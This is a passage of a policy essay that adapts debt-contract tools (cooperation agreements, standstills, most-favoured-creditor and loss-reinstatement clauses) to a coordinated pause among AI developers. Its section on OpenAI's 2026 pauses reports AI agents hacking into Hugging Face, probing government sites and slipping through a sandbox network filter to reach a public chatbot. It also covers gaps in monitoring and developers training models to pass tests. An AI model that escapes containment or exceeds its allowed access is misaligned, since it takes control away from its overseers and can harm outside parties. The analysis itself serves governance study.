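Cooperation agreements have much the same selling rules and remedies as lock-ups. Most last between three and 18 months, and end early if the group approves a deal or the borrower files for bankruptcy. A member who dislikes the approved deal can usually decline to take part, but cannot make a separate one. Some agreements bind dissenters to the group's decision.

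The first lenders to sign a cooperation agreement can usually put new money into the deal and collect the fees for doing so, while latecomers may have only a few business days to qualify for the same terms. *Cooperation Agreements 101* (Rothenberg, 2026) describes three levels of recovery, in which initial members recover the most, later members less, and lenders outside the group the least. These differences give lenders a much stronger reason to sign early than a 1 percent fee does.

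The cooperation agreement among the lenders of Optimum Communications, a cable company, is probably the largest. Optimum is suing the lenders under antitrust law and says it has not seen the agreement, so its description may be wrong in places. Debtwire's *Optimum Communications claims its creditors control leveraged finance market* reports Optimum's allegations that the group holds 99 percent of its loans and bonds, that seven large investment firms sit on the steering committee, and that any deal needs two-thirds support. The agreement began in July 2024 and runs for 18 months, with an option to extend it for 18 more. Some members told Optimum privately that they would like to discuss a deal but the agreement prevented them.

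### Have the agreements protected lenders?

The use of cooperation agreements grew very quickly. According to Optimum's complaint, there were 45 new agreements in the United States in 2024, compared with an average of four a year from 2018 to 2023. Coercive deals were spreading too. LSTA cites counts of 8 in 2022, 30 in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 47 in 2025. Cooperation agreements may explain why the number of coercive deals stopped rising, but so might the Serta ruling, which came just before 2025 began.

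Lenders have good reason to want protection. Alternative Credit Investor's *Creditor-on-creditor violence heats up as lenders weaponise co-ops* cites a Moody's finding that the losing lenders in these fights recovered 14 cents on the dollar, compared with 57 cents for senior lenders to companies that went bankrupt without such a deal. The deals seldom rescue the borrower either. In ECGI's *Liability Management's Limited Runway*, Mark Roe and Vasile Rotaru studied 89 coercive deals and found that only 22 percent of borrowers had avoided both bankruptcy and another default after two years, and 7 percent after three. Feltman, Kleinhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Liability Management 2026*, point to successes such as Lumen and Carvana. The borrowers were all in trouble before the deals, so the failures don't show what effect the deals had.

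There is much less evidence on whether cooperation agreements help. Seaton's student thesis, *The Value And Legality Of Lender Cooperation Agreements*, found that when lenders announce one, the borrower's shares fall and the total value of the company tends to rise modestly, while the price of its debt may rise or fall. But a group can block a deal. According to ION Analytics, holders of close to 80 percent of the bonds of DISH DBS, a satellite TV company, extended their agreement to March 2026 while opposing a sale that required them to give up $1.6 billion. The buyer, DirecTV, dropped the purchase in November 2024. The agreement also made the bonds harder to sell, since most buyers had to join the group.

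Troutman Pepper (2024) points out that a cooperation agreement cannot stop a deal that the loan terms already allow without a vote. Seaton describes "offensive" agreements, in which lenders assemble a bare majority to carry out an uptier, the kind of deal cooperation agreements were meant to guard against. Doug Mintz, a restructuring lawyer quoted in Alternative Credit Investor, says that in some groups, members outside the steering committee consent to it "packing any and all value it wants" into its own fees. Parikh (2023), in *Creditors Strike Back*, adds that borrowers have many ways to split a group and that its members may not be loyal to one another.

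Borrowers have tried to ban cooperation agreements in their loan terms. Octus' *Covenants 101* lists five methods, including a plain prohibition, a forced sale of a member's loans and the loss of its vote. Feng (2025), in *Market Alert*, describes a version in which the borrower counts a cooperating lender's votes in the same proportions as those of the other lenders, so a member's own debt could help pass a deal it opposes. Investors have refused nearly all of these terms, but Optimum got them into its November 2025 and January 2026 financings, and Warner Bros. Discovery put similar language in a 2025 bond. The effort borrowers have put into these bans is perhaps the best evidence that the agreements give lenders real bargaining power.

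### Drafting the clauses for AI developers

Suppose five developers agree to stop training models above a certain size. The table adapts the main debt clauses to their agreement.

| Term | In debt contracts | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 to 18 months in most cooperation agreements | 6 months, with a vote on renewal after 4 |
| Leaving | Only for reasons on a list | 90 days' notice, during which the leaver stays paused |
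| Selling | Void unless the buyer signs | No delivery of weights, chips or a business until the recipient signs |
| Later purchases | Covered automatically | Covers any developer that a member buys, founds or funds |
| One member's breach | The others stay bound while loyal lenders hold 67 percent | The others stay bound unless the defector is close to the frontier |
| Milestones | Court dates | Evaluators on site by day 30, first report by day 60 |
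| Early signers | Better terms in the final deal | A seat on the committee that chooses evaluators |
| Directors' way out | Whenever they think their duties require it | Only after listed events, with an outside lawyer's written opinion |

A short term makes the agreement easier to sign, because a company that regrets joining can leave after six months. But members can spend those months ordering chips and designing their next models, then all start training on the day the pause ends. Holding the renewal vote two months before that day would at least give governments and evaluators some warning.

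The notice period takes away the advantage of surprise. Suppose the other members would need two months to discover that one of them had resumed work and another month to restart their own. A developer that could leave without notice would gain a three-month head start. With 90 days' notice it gains no head start, because the others can prepare and restart on the same day. To get one, it would have to breach the agreement, and a court can act on that.

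The clause on what happens when one member breaches is harder to adapt from debt agreements. A lender that stays in a lock-up after another defects loses little, but a developer that stays paused while a close rival trains could lose its market. Companies are unlikely to sign a contract that requires this. But if every defection released everyone, any member could end the pause, and the evaluators might have to keep quiet about a minor breach to preserve the agreement. Members could agree in advance which companies are close enough to the frontier that their defection would release the others, and review the list at each renewal.

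**Weights and chips.** A bond sale can be voided because the bond can be returned to the seller. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a file, and a court that cancels their sale cannot be sure the buyer has deleted every copy. The recipient therefore has to sign the agreement before receiving the weights. The transfer clause should cover renting as well as selling, just as Marelli's definition of a transfer covered lending and pledging. Otherwise a paused developer could profit from leasing its idle chips to an outsider, which would undermine its own pause.

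Staff are harder to cover because a contract between companies cannot bind a researcher who resigns. California, where most of the largest American developers are based, voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a pact between rivals not to hire each other's staff would raise antitrust problems. An agreement could still bind members in their role as employers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another signatory of the 2023 White House commitments, and licensed its models without buying the company. A clause that covered only mergers would have missed that deal. A better clause would apply whenever a company hires, say, a quarter of a member's research staff within a year, and would bar the member from licensing its models to that company unless the company signs the agreement.

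If AI developers copied Marelli's fiduciary out, their boards could leave whenever they decided that their duties to shareholders required it. A board would be most likely to decide this when leaving had become very profitable, which is when the other members need the promise to hold. Directors don't usually need such a clause, since a company normally can't abandon an ordinary contract just because a better opportunity has come up. A board might reasonably insist on being able to leave if a government ordered the company to resume the work it had paused, or if evaluators found that an outsider had overtaken the members. The contract could list such events, and if something unlisted happened, a company could leave when the contract's short term expired.

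Every pause will need exceptions, and Serta shows how much damage an undefined one can do. Members would probably want to continue safety research, for example. If the contract did not define it, a developer could train a stronger model and call the project a study of how to control stronger models. A better exception would cap each project's computing power and require the evaluators to approve the project beforehand.

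### What a court could order

A judge can enforce a lock-up by ordering a lender to vote as it agreed. An order to stop a training run would also be fairly simple, since the developer would have to refrain from something. Courts can issue temporary orders within days if the evidence is strong. A developer that disobeyed would face fines, often rising daily, until it complied. As in Argentina's case, the order could also reach a company that knowingly helped the developer disobey, such as a cloud provider.

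If the run has already finished, the judge would have to decide what to do with the model. The contract could require the developer not to use or release it, and to delete the weights. The US Federal Trade Commission obtained something similar in a 2021 settlement, which required the photo app Everalbum to delete the algorithms it had built from users' photos. But an AI developer would still know any better training method it had learned from the forbidden run. Orders would also have much less force against a Chinese developer with few assets in the United States.

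Any court would need proof, and the members would have it only if the contract let evaluators share their findings. Members should also agree in advance, as Marelli's lenders did, that money is an inadequate remedy and that nobody has to prove a loss. This would not bind the judge, but it would save weeks of argument when each week of training matters.

### Who would sue

The other developers are the obvious plaintiffs, but each has reasons to let another one sue. The developer that sues pays the legal fees and may have to hand over confidential documents, while all the compliant members benefit. Octus notes that the cooperation agreement it examined did not oblige any member to become a plaintiff. A developer that discovers a breach may also prefer to use it as an excuse to resume training, especially if it already wanted to end the pause.

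The public has more at stake than any developer, but an agreement modeled on a typical debt contract would give it no rights, because such contracts give none to outsiders. Marelli's lock-up made an exception. It let Deutsche Bank and the agents for the loans that funded the bankruptcy enforce certain clauses as outsiders, and the signatories needed consent from the bank or the agents to amend those clauses. Developers could give the same rights to their auditor or to a nonprofit with money set aside for lawsuits. Neither would have a model to train, so neither would gain from letting the pause collapse. The agreement would have to bar members from dismissing the enforcer while a complaint was pending.

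### Could damages deter a company that expects to win?

Suppose breaking the agreement raises a developer's chance of winning the race by *g*, winning is worth *V*, and the developer has a probability *q* of having to pay damages *D*. Breach is profitable whenever the expected gain, *gV*, is greater than the expected damages, *qD*. If winning is worth $500 billion and breach raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is $50 billion. If the developer has an even chance of having to pay, damages would need to exceed $100 billion to deter a breach.

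Ordinary contract damages would probably be far lower. These damages compensate the other members for losses they can prove, and courts are reluctant to award profits that a company might have made from a model it never built. If the other members could prove losses of $5 billion, the expected cost of breach would be $2.5 billion, a twentieth of the expected gain. Damages would not cover harm to the public. Developers could agree on larger sums in advance, though the law limits what they can collect as a penalty.

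Delay also weakens damages as a deterrent. Serta's excluded lenders waited more than four years for the appeal ruling, which sent their claims back for further litigation. A developer that believes advanced AI will transform the economy within a few years has little reason to fear a judgment that arrives after that. Bankruptcy would limit what a developer pays, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer that bets everything on the race can pay the damages out of its winnings if it wins, and may have little left to collect if it loses.

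Apart from their contracts, lenders also keep their promises because they expect to deal with each other again. Optimum complains in its lawsuit that the same firms lend to many of the same companies, so a lender that breaks ranks risks exclusion from the next group. AI developers could threaten a defector in the same way, by refusing to share safety research or denying it a place in later agreements. This threat might restrain a company that expects to face the same rivals in ten years, but it would matter little to one that expects to win outright.

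## Standstill agreements: stopping while a settlement is worked out

A lock-up protects a deal that already exists. At the start of a debt crisis nobody has drafted a deal, and often nobody knows how much the borrower can pay. Creditors may then sign a standstill, an agreement to take no action for a fixed period while they find out. Each keeps its whole claim, so a standstill costs them much less than a haircut. AI developers might likewise find it easier to agree to stop for two months than to agree on how fast to develop AI over the next ten years.

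### What creditors freeze

INSOL International, an association of insolvency professionals, published eight principles for company standstills in 2000 and revised them in 2017. Under these principles, creditors agree not to sue, seize assets or reduce what the company owes them, though they may sell their claims to someone else. The company agrees to do nothing that would leave them worse off than they were when the standstill began. It also opens its books to the creditors and their advisers, who keep what they learn confidential. A standstill usually lasts a few weeks or months, and the creditors can extend it if the talks are going well.

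The principles grew out of the London Approach, a method that the Bank of England encouraged British banks to use with struggling companies. The banks kept their credit lines open while accountants reviewed the business, then decided together whether to rescue it. They also kept track of how much each bank was owed. Suppose a company owes two banks 10 each when the standstill begins. Its customers' payments go into its account at the first bank, reducing that debt to 6, while it borrows more from the second, raising that debt to 14. If the company eventually pays half of what it owes, the first bank loses 3 and the second loses 7. Under a loss-sharing agreement, the first pays the second 2, so each loses 5, half of what it was owed when the standstill began.

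A company in a standstill may still need cash for wages, and the INSOL principles say that any new loan should be repaid first. Suppose the company owes 100, borrows another 10, and can pay 60 in the end. If every lender ranked equally, the new lender would get back only 5.45, so nobody would make the loan. With priority, the new lender gets 10 and the others share 50. The others still gain if the company would have been worth less than 50 without the loan.

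The London Approach needed every bank's consent, and the Bank of England couldn't order anyone to take part. But the Bank supervised the banks until 1998, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. The approach weakened in the 1990s, when banks began selling their loans to funds that the Bank did not supervise.

### Stops that a court imposes

In the United States, a bankruptcy filing immediately stops nearly all lawsuits, seizures and debt collection against the company, whether or not its creditors agree. Marelli's filing in June 2025 triggered this protection, called the automatic stay. A creditor can ask the judge to lift the stay, for example because its collateral is losing value. The company can also recover many of the payments that creditors obtained in the 90 days before the filing, which removes much of the reward for collecting at the last minute. A pause agreement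 would need a similar rule for a developer that rushes a training run through just before the pause begins.

No such stay protects a state. When Hamilton Reserve Bank sued Sri Lanka over its unpaid bond, Judge Denise Cote suspended the case in late 2023 at Sri Lanka's request, which the American, British and French governments supported. She extended the suspension during 2024 while Sri Lanka negotiated with its other creditors. Each suspension had an end date, so Sri Lanka had to justify the next one. Hamilton lost time, but interest kept building on its claim. The suspensions rested on the judge's general power to manage her cases, and another judge might have refused.

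### The G20 suspension of 2020 and 2021

In April 2020, as the pandemic closed economies, the G20 governments offered to suspend payments on their loans to 73 poor countries. The suspension was extended twice and ran from May 2020 to the end of 2021. Borrowers still owed the money, with interest, but could repay it over several years. In return, they promised to spend the savings on the crisis and to disclose more about their debts. Forty-eight countries took part and postponed about $12.9 billion in payments.

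The G20 also called on private creditors to offer the same terms, but only one did, and those that refused faced no penalty. Many borrowers never asked private creditors for relief, because they feared that rating agencies would treat the request as a default and that investors would stop lending. Countries therefore went on paying bondholders and banks while creditor governments waited for their money, so some of the relief probably ended up with lenders who had given none. China classed the China Development Bank, a large state-owned lender, as a commercial creditor outside the scheme. Members of a voluntary pause among AI developers might similarly dispute whether a subsidiary or state laboratory was covered.

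The IMF reports that in recent restructurings some creditors have pushed for terms that oblige the government to keep supplying information, so that creditors are better informed before the next crisis. It warns that this burdens governments with few staff.

### Debt pause clauses

A government can also arrange a standstill years in advance. Under a debt pause clause, the borrower can postpone payments after a defined shock, such as a hurricane, without asking anyone. It still owes the money, and interest usually keeps accruing. Grenada put such a clause in the bonds issued in its 2015 restructuring and first used it after Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024. Whether the storm qualified depended on a regional insurance fund's estimate of the damage, so neither Grenada nor its bondholders could argue about how bad it had been.

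A measured trigger can miss the event it is meant to detect. Beryl also hit Jamaica, which had a $150 million catastrophe bond, a form of insurance that pays out after a severe enough storm. The payout depended on air pressure, which did not fall far enough, so Jamaica received nothing from the bond. An AI developer that agreed to pause automatically after a defined event would gain the same certainty, but its trigger could also miss an event that called for a pause.

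### The five steps of a coordinated pause

The closest thing to a standstill for AI is the scheme in which a failed test triggers a pause. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the full scheme in five steps. The plan is narrower than the general six-month halt proposed in that year's open letter.

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to hack computers or helping to develop biological weapons.
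2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with any similar models. It also holds back their release, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers receive a notice and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally while a third party oversees the work.
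5. The developers resume once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The plan has four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the power at each step.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who notifies the others | Who checks compliance | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody; results are public | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the press | Each developer for itself |
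| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett ranked voluntary pausing last because companies would face only public pressure, which can fade. They doubted that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement, and noted that a company could break one and pay the penalty. They thought the version with a mutual auditor was the most promising for the near future, and wanted a legal requirement eventually. The antitrust risk also varies among the versions. They cited an expert survey in which 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous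 capabilities, but acknowledged that there was no empirical evidence yet that their plan would help.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since provided some evidence on what a single company can do. After its agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed that work in stages. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it decided on 7 August that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It then announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold afterward, while smaller ones continued.

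Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold. OpenAI paused without proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, saying it "cannot rule out" that it had. Similarly, banks usually sign a standstill before they know whether the borrower is insolvent.

Anthropic did not join in. Days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it had cited its 186-page risk report and argued that it had no need to pause while its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, carried on after OpenAI reported a dangerous model, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's plan it would at least have had to stop work on any similar model.

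The September pause followed another escape. On 20 September an agent working on a search task got through a gap in its test environment's network filter and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most advanced models and said it would never restart the run in which the escape happened. ChatGPT stayed available throughout. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI's condition for resuming, that it be "confident that we have additional safeguards". KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, with no internet access during frontier training.

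Three days before that restart, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks but OpenAI still had to limit unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

A company acting alone can evidently stop quickly and without permission, but it bears the losses itself. OpenAI lost two weeks of some of its most important training in August and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It decided by itself when to stop, what to stop and when to start again. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. Everyone involved works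 for OpenAI or sits on its board. OpenAI can end a pause whenever it feels confident and has not promised rivals otherwise, so they have little reason to rely on it.

### What should trigger a pause?

Most debt triggers, such as a bankruptcy filing, are facts that nobody can dispute for long. A failed AI test is much harder to define, because a test may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. A false alarm also does more harm when the pause covers every developer.

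Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and each test of a safe model has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, and any false alarm would stop all five companies. If the agreement required a second, independent test to confirm a failure, the chance would fall to about 5 percent. But if each test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time, both tests would catch it only 81 percent of the time. The agreement could avoid some of this trade-off by stopping a model after one failed test, and stopping the other developers only if a second test confirms the failure within, say, ten days.

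A second evaluator would also make the trigger harder to abuse. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer might hold back its rivals by faking a failed test, and that a lagging developer might do the same to catch up. They also expect some developers to train models to pass the tests, and suggest keeping part of each test secret.

The bigger danger is that a developer avoids finding out whether its model would fail a test. A developer that tests honestly and fails has to stop, and if the others may resume a month before it does, it loses a month against all of them. In a debt standstill, by contrast, a creditor gains nothing by hiding the company's losses from itself. A pause that stops every developer for the same length of time would remove much of the penalty for honest testing, though a company about to release a profitable model would still prefer not to know the result.

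### How long, how wide and who decides

Alaga and Schuett set no maximum length for the pause. It lasts until the developers meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause. This makes sense for the dangerous model but is much less attractive for other models, since a company whose models had passed every test might have to wait indefinitely for a rival to solve its problem.

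The Sri Lankan case suggests a compromise. The developer whose model failed would stay stopped until it met the threshold. The other developers' pause would expire after 60 days unless the auditor gave written reasons for renewing it, and each renewal would last no more than 60 days. An expiry date makes the pause less likely to become permanent by neglect, but an uncooperative developer could simply wait for it, so the auditor would have to be ready to renew.

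Scope is harder to settle, because the plan stops work on "similar" models without defining the word. Two models might be similar in size, design, training data or ability. OpenAI's August pause was narrow, covering reinforcement learning on models meant for release but letting smaller training runs continue. A narrow pause disrupts less work, so companies will accept it more readily, but it is also easier to evade. The parties should agree on a definition before the first failure, for instance by counting a model as similar if it scores within a set margin of the failed one on the same test.

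The auditor would have to decide any cases the definition left unclear. Alaga and Schuett recognise that developers may be reluctant to give one auditor so much power when a wrong decision could cost them billions. The Bank of England could persuade banks because it supervised them. An AI auditor paid by the developers would have much less influence, and would need the same protection from dismissal as an outside enforcer.

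Restarting is the one stage for which OpenAI has published a useful test. When it withdrew a long-running model from internal use in July, it replayed some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards switched on. OpenAI said the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and what they missed was minor. The test covered only a small set of known failures, so it could not show what the model might do next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* later proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Developers in a coordinated pause could adopt both measures and give the results to the auditor, who would decide whether work could restart.

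### Does a pause keep everyone in the same position?

A standstill works because creditors know what each of them held on the starting date and can move money between themselves at the end if the balance has shifted. AI developers have no equivalent, because each one's position depends on the abilities of models it may not have released, and a later payment can't restore a lost lead.

A pause that covers only similar models can erase a lead, because a rival far enough behind has no similar model yet. It is allowed to continue, and could catch up before the leader has fixed the problem. American companies that paused alone could lose their lead over Chinese ones in the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours a global halt, estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial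 Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

Preparing the next model during a pause can also cancel out much of the delay. Suppose a developer's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and better methods double what each chip can do every eight months. It then stops all large training runs for four months, but keeps buying chips and does research at half speed. Its chips grow by 36 percent and its methods improve by 19 percent, so its next run can use 61 percent more effective compute than before the pause, compared with 92 percent more if it had never stopped. At its normal rate it would have reached 61 percent in just under three months, so the four-month pause has delayed it by about one month. The real delay would be longer if the developer learns much of what it needs from the large runs it skipped.

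Alaga and Schuett make the same point without the figures, and warn that a pause could end in a sudden jump in capability. The agreement could limit the jump by capping the first training run after a restart at the size of the largest run before the pause, then raising the cap in steps. A developer with a large chip order due during the pause would probably resist the cap, though one that had bought fewer chips would welcome it. The pause could also cover algorithmic research, but safety research often improves capabilities too, and a contract that banned both would defeat the purpose of the pause.

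### What outsiders can verify

Creditors in a standstill can hire accountants to read one company's books, but developers in a coordinated pause would have to check each other without handing over the details of how they train their models.

| What a developer claims | Possible evidence | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| It is running no very large training job | Chip sales, electricity use, cloud contracts | Jobs split between sites or hidden among ordinary work |
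| Its chips are only serving customers | Monitoring inside the data centre | Reinforcement learning, which also has models answering many questions |
| It has stopped the restricted research | Interviews, whistleblowers, inspection of records | Small experiments and staff who keep thinking |
| The model in use is the one that evaluators tested | Fingerprints of the model's weights, or matching answers to secret questions | Changes made after the test |

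The smaller the forbidden training run, the harder a ban is to check. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, which several models already exceeded in 2025, and monitoring those above 10²². Suppose a chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. A thousand of these chips could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under five days, while a run of 10²⁷ operations would keep 100,000 of them busy for about 46 days. An outsider has a fair chance of noticing the larger run from electricity use and chip purchases alone, but the smaller one could go unnoticed at a company that owns hundreds of thousands of chips.

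Random inspection has the same limits. Suppose a company's chips are divided into 500 blocks of 1,000, and inspectors examine a random 5 percent of the blocks each week. If the company hides a run on ten blocks for eight weeks, and inspectors always recognise the run when they examine a block it uses, they have a 98 percent chance of catching it. If the run uses one block, the chance over eight weeks is 34 percent, and a run that ends within a week faces only one inspection. A coordinated pause would therefore be easier to verify if it limited only runs close to the frontier in size. The treaty that Scher and colleagues want would be harder to verify because it aims to stop progress altogether, so they also propose tracking new chips from the factory and asking intelligence agencies to help find existing ones.

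The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit in autumn 2026 could fill some of the gap. A person with an employee's access can read the records of training jobs, question engineers and see whether a run has actually stopped. But an evaluator may see only what the company records. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reports. OpenAI's monitors were also built to catch misbehaving models, but a rival that had paused would want to know about misconduct by managers.

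By November, OpenAI could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A coordinated pause could let an outside auditor give that order, or at least receive an automatic record whenever someone gives or reverses it. Other developers would need a similar switch, and the auditor would have to know that each company's switch reached every data centre it used, including rented ones.

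Evaluators inside American companies still could not tell what a Chinese developer was doing. Governments would have to arrange access to Chinese developers, and in September 2026 they were only beginning to talk. Condon reports that Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, then told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

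## Clauses that make refusal or breach costly

A creditor can usually refuse a standstill at little cost, as nearly all private lenders did when the G20 suspended payments in 2020. Other debt clauses make it more expensive to refuse a deal or break one. Four have rough counterparts in AI: exit consents, most favoured creditor clauses, comparability of treatment and loss reinstatement clauses.

### Exit consents

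In an exchange offer with exit consents, each bondholder who accepts the new bond also votes to delete protections from the old one. In older New York bonds, a majority could usually change most terms other than the payment terms, including limits on further borrowing and the right to demand full repayment if the borrower defaulted on another debt. Holders vote just before they hand in their bonds, so the deletions hurt only holders who keep the old bonds. Khosa and colleagues list exit consents among the defences against holdouts. Ecuador used them in 2000, and holders of more than 95 percent of its bonds accepted.

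The leading American case is *Katz v. Oak Industries* (1986). Oak, a struggling electronics company, had a buyer for part of its business, but the buyer insisted that holders of at least 85 percent of Oak's debt accept an exchange. To exchange their bonds, holders had to vote to remove the old bonds' protections, and a bondholder named Katz called this coercion. William Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, agreed that the offer pressured holders but held that pressure alone was not wrongful. He asked whether the people who wrote the bond contract would have banned the tactic if they had thought of it, and found no sign that they would have. It helped Oak that every holder got the same offer.

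In *Assenagon v. Irish Bank Resolution Corporation* (2012), an English judge limited how harshly a majority of creditors can penalize holdouts. Anglo Irish Bank, which the Irish state had rescued, offered its junior noteholders new notes worth 20 cents for each euro of the old ones. Holders who accepted had to vote to let the bank buy back the remaining notes for one cent per €1,000. Suppose the old notes would have been worth 40 cents per euro if everyone had refused. A holder who expected the vote to pass would still accept, because 20 cents is better than almost nothing, so the offer could succeed even if every holder wanted it to fail. About 92 percent voted yes, and Assenagon, a fund that had refused, received €170 for notes with a face value of €17 million. Mr Justice Briggs ruled the vote unlawful because the majority had used a power meant for the benefit of all holders to destroy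 the minority's property.

American corporate bonds sold to the public have a further protection under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which forbids impairing a holder's right to payment without that holder's consent. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), lenders to a chain of for-profit colleges planned to seize its assets and sell them to a new subsidiary, which would pay only the noteholders who had agreed. Marblegate, a fund that refused, would keep a valid claim on a company with no assets. The Second Circuit allowed the plan by two votes to one. It read the Act as protecting the payment terms and the right to sue over them, but not the borrower's ability to pay.

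### Most favoured creditor clauses

A creditor may refuse to sign early because it fears that a later signer will get more. A most favoured creditor clause removes that fear by requiring the borrower to match, for early signers, any better recovery it gives later creditors.

Suppose a government has settled $10 billion of bonds at 60 cents on the dollar, and one remaining bank, owed $500 million, demands 70. Agreeing would cost an extra $50 million without the clause but $1.05 billion with it, because the government would also have to pay the settled bondholders another 10 cents on the dollar. The government can therefore credibly tell the bank that it will not pay more. Argentina's 2005 bonds had such a clause, which helps explain why Argentina refused to pay NML in 2014.

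The promise binds only the borrower, and each contract has exceptions. Sri Lanka excluded payments that a court orders in a final judgment, because Hamilton Reserve Bank was already suing it. This exception lets Sri Lanka obey a judgment without breaching its new bonds, but it also leaves holdouts free to seek payment in court. Ghana's clause covers some international lenders that might otherwise claim special status.

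According to the IMF, nobody has tested the recent clauses in court. It thinks they can speed up a bond deal by reassuring bondholders who settle first, and can strengthen the government's position against creditors who settle later. But enforcing a clause would probably cause another restructuring, so bondholders may overlook a small breach. Meeting the clause can also cost too much when the last claim is small or its owner provides essential trade finance.

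### Comparability of treatment

Governments that lend to other governments want similar protection against private lenders. The Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments, grants debt relief on condition that the borrower obtains comparable terms from its other creditors. Otherwise the borrower might use the relief to pay bondholders. The club judges whether terms are comparable by the change in payments due, the loss in present value and the extension of repayment dates.

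Zambia's restructuring shows how strictly official creditors can apply the comparability test. Zambia reached a deal with its bondholders in October 2023, but its official creditors, including China and Paris Club members, rejected it as too generous to the bondholders. Zambia had to renegotiate and completed the exchange only in June 2024. Bondholders complained that official creditors shared too little about their own terms and how they judged comparability. The IMF reports that official creditors had shared these details only with advisers bound by confidentiality agreements, though creditor governments have since promised more openness.

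A private lender does not sign the agreement between the governments and the borrower, so it has no legal duty to match the relief the governments give. The governments can threaten to withdraw that relief from the borrower, who then has to persuade the lender to do the same as they did.

### Loss reinstatement

A creditor that forgives principal risks a second loss if the debtor defaults again. Suppose a country owes 100 to governments and 100 to bondholders. The governments agree to be paid later but keep their full claim, while the bondholders cut theirs to 70. If the country defaults again and can pay only 85, a proportional split gives the bondholders 35. A loss reinstatement clause would restore their claim to 100 and raise their payout to 42.5, with the extra 7.5 coming out of the governments' share.

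The IMF calculated what three recent clauses would restore.

| Country | Relief that bondholders gave | Principal the clause would restore | Increase in the new bonds' principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | $4.64 billion | $4.83 billion | 51% |
| Sri Lanka | $3.05 billion | $3.03 billion | 28% |
| Zambia | $0.81 billion | $0.85 billion | 28% |

Ukraine's clause goes further and would restore holders to the position they would have had without the exchange. No country has yet triggered any of these clauses. The IMF worries most about broad triggers. A government that could still pay might trigger a clause by publishing its debt figures late, and some clauses make the whole debt due automatically, so bondholders could not choose to overlook the lapse. The clauses could also make a second restructuring harder and dilute the claims of anyone who lends in between. The IMF recommends that they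 expire once enough time has passed.

Courts generally accept clauses that restore the original debt if the debtor breaches. In *Thompson v. Hudson* (1869), the House of Lords let a creditor forgive part of a debt on condition of punctual payment and claim the whole when the debtor paid late, since the debtor then owed only what it had owed before. A clause that demands more than a fair return to the old position is less likely to be enforced. In 2020 New York's highest court refused to let Columbia University collect years of future rent from a supermarket chain that had missed payments under an agreement to give up its lease, a sum several times what the chain had agreed to pay.

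### Escape clauses in AI safety frameworks

Some AI developers have also reserved the right to withdraw a concession if another party misbehaves. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

The clause is narrower than the announcement suggests. It applies to systems with what OpenAI rates as High or Critical capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may then adjust "the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area" only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards stay "at a level more protective than the other AI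 developer". According to the framework, the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

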